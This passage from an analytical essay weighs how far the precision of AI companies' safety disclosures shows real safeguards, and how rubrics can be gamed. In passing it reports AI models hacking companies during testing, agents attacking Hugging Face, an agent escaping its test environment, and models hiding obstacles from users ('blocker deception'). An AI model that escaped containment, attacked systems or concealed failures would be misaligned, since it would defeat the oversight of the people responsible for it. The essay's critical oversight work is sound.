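Comparing companies makes it easier to assess their excuses for vague wording. By August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had outlined their safeguards against bioweapons misuse and published what Stein-Perlman considers decent evidence that these worked. xAI wrote only that it had "deployed filters," without explaining what the filters were or how well they worked. Since two competitors had already given more detail, the need for secrecy is a weak explanation for xAI's wording. However, the same reasoning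 would have counted against Google DeepMind, which was in fact using classifiers.

A weak sign can also be worth acting on if the action is only to ask questions. Suppose that overlooking a hollow process does ten times as much harm as investigating a sound one. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a process is hollow exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the starting case, even a precisely described process has a 21% chance of being hollow, so a regulator with unlimited staff should investigate every process regardless of wording.

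Wording can help reviewers with limited time a little in deciding which processes to investigate. If they could investigate only 20 of the 100 processes in the starting case, they would find 8 hollow ones on average by choosing at random and about 10 by choosing only from the vaguely described ones. Finding about two more is worth the little effort of reading the descriptions, but the difference is too small to justify accusing anyone on the basis of wording.

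### Writing to satisfy the rubric

The most serious objection is that grading changes what companies write. Consider this invented claim:

*Fourteen biologists spent 210 hours over nine days sending 3,000 requests to the release version, through the API, with all safeguards on. Under our published rubric for judging answers, 18 of the answers (0.6%) gave useful help with a bioweapon.*

This would probably score 2-2-2-2 on the four-field sheet. Yet the company might have approved the launch before the results arrived, in which case the test could not have influenced it, however well the company described the test. If the company instead told the biologists to use only simple requests that it knew the model would refuse, the low rate would reflect the requests more than the model.

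Hiring fourteen biologists costs a large developer little compared with delaying a launch. Once graders reward numbers of testers and hours, a company with a hollow process has a strong reason to produce those numbers. In the starting case, vague wording stops being informative when such companies write vaguely only 50% of the time, the same rate as other companies. If their rate falls below 50%, a reader who still trusts precise wording will do worse than one who ignores wording.

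Precise wording can be useful to a company even without a rubric. Leike told *The New Yorker*, in a remark thezvi quotes, that OpenAI's 20% pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool." Researchers who worried about AI risk had a reason to stay as long as they believed the number. A vaguer promise, such as "substantial resources," might have persuaded fewer of them.

Companies can also meet a precise standard by making it easier. In 2025, Anthropic said its security protected its models from theft by most attackers, including organized criminals. Its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the models' weights. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, presumably because it couldn't meet the old version. The exclusion matters because a criminal who hacks such an insider may get the same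 access. A grader who scored only the final text would have credited Anthropic for stating the exclusion clearly.

Precise claims may also cover the wrong conditions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, argued in September that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how the companies themselves use a model, as Gioino reports. When Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions. Readers of a system card could learn little about that danger even if every figure about the public version were correct.

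Graders can limit this problem but probably can't remove it. Documents written before a rubric existed are better evidence, because no company could have tailored them to it. The STREAM scores for the three reports from spring 2025 have this advantage. If a company's scores later jump, graders could ask whether its testing changed or only its writing. They can also give more weight to results that make the company look bad, since it has little reason to invent those.

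Details that a company publishes only to score well on a rubric can still be useful. If it reports the number of requests in a test and the criteria for judging answers, outsiders can repeat the test with harder requests.

### Better signs to combine with wording

A stated result that changed a decision is probably the best evidence to consider alongside precise wording, because a hollow process by definition doesn't affect decisions. OpenAI's change to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests is a modest example. A larger one came in September, when OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months and disclosed that another agent had escaped its test environment, according to Gioino. The second escape is evidence that OpenAI's containment was still inadequate, so graders should record the failure along with the response.

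Suppose reviewers can find such a decision for 40% of sound processes and 10% of hollow ones, however the processes are described. In the starting case, a vaguely described process would have a 52% chance of being hollow. Finding a changed decision would lower this to 21%, the same as for precise wording alone, while searching and finding none would raise it to 62%. This evidence is scattered across many documents, but the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyzes what is publicly known about how companies responded to evaluations. Graders could keep a similar record for each developer.

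An admitted failure is a good sign if the company could have kept quiet. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by the time OpenAI confirmed its role on July 21. The GPT-6.2 system card includes a more voluntary admission. It has a section on "blocker deception," in which a model fails to mention an obstacle that stopped its work, and reports that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Companies could learn to include a few harmless admissions, so a grader should ask whether an admitted failure matters to the company's main safety conclusion.

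Corrections, such as OpenAI's replacement of Astra's HealthBench scores, show that somebody kept checking after publication. It is more reassuring when a company finds its own error than when an outsider does, as METR did with the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

A long record without corrections can be suspicious. If each of the 74 precise claims in a card has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, three such cards have only about an 11% chance of containing no errors. A company that publishes that many precise claims and never corrects one may not be looking for mistakes, or may be fixing them without telling readers. A grader can't infer the same about a company that writes vaguely, because its claims contain little that could need correcting.
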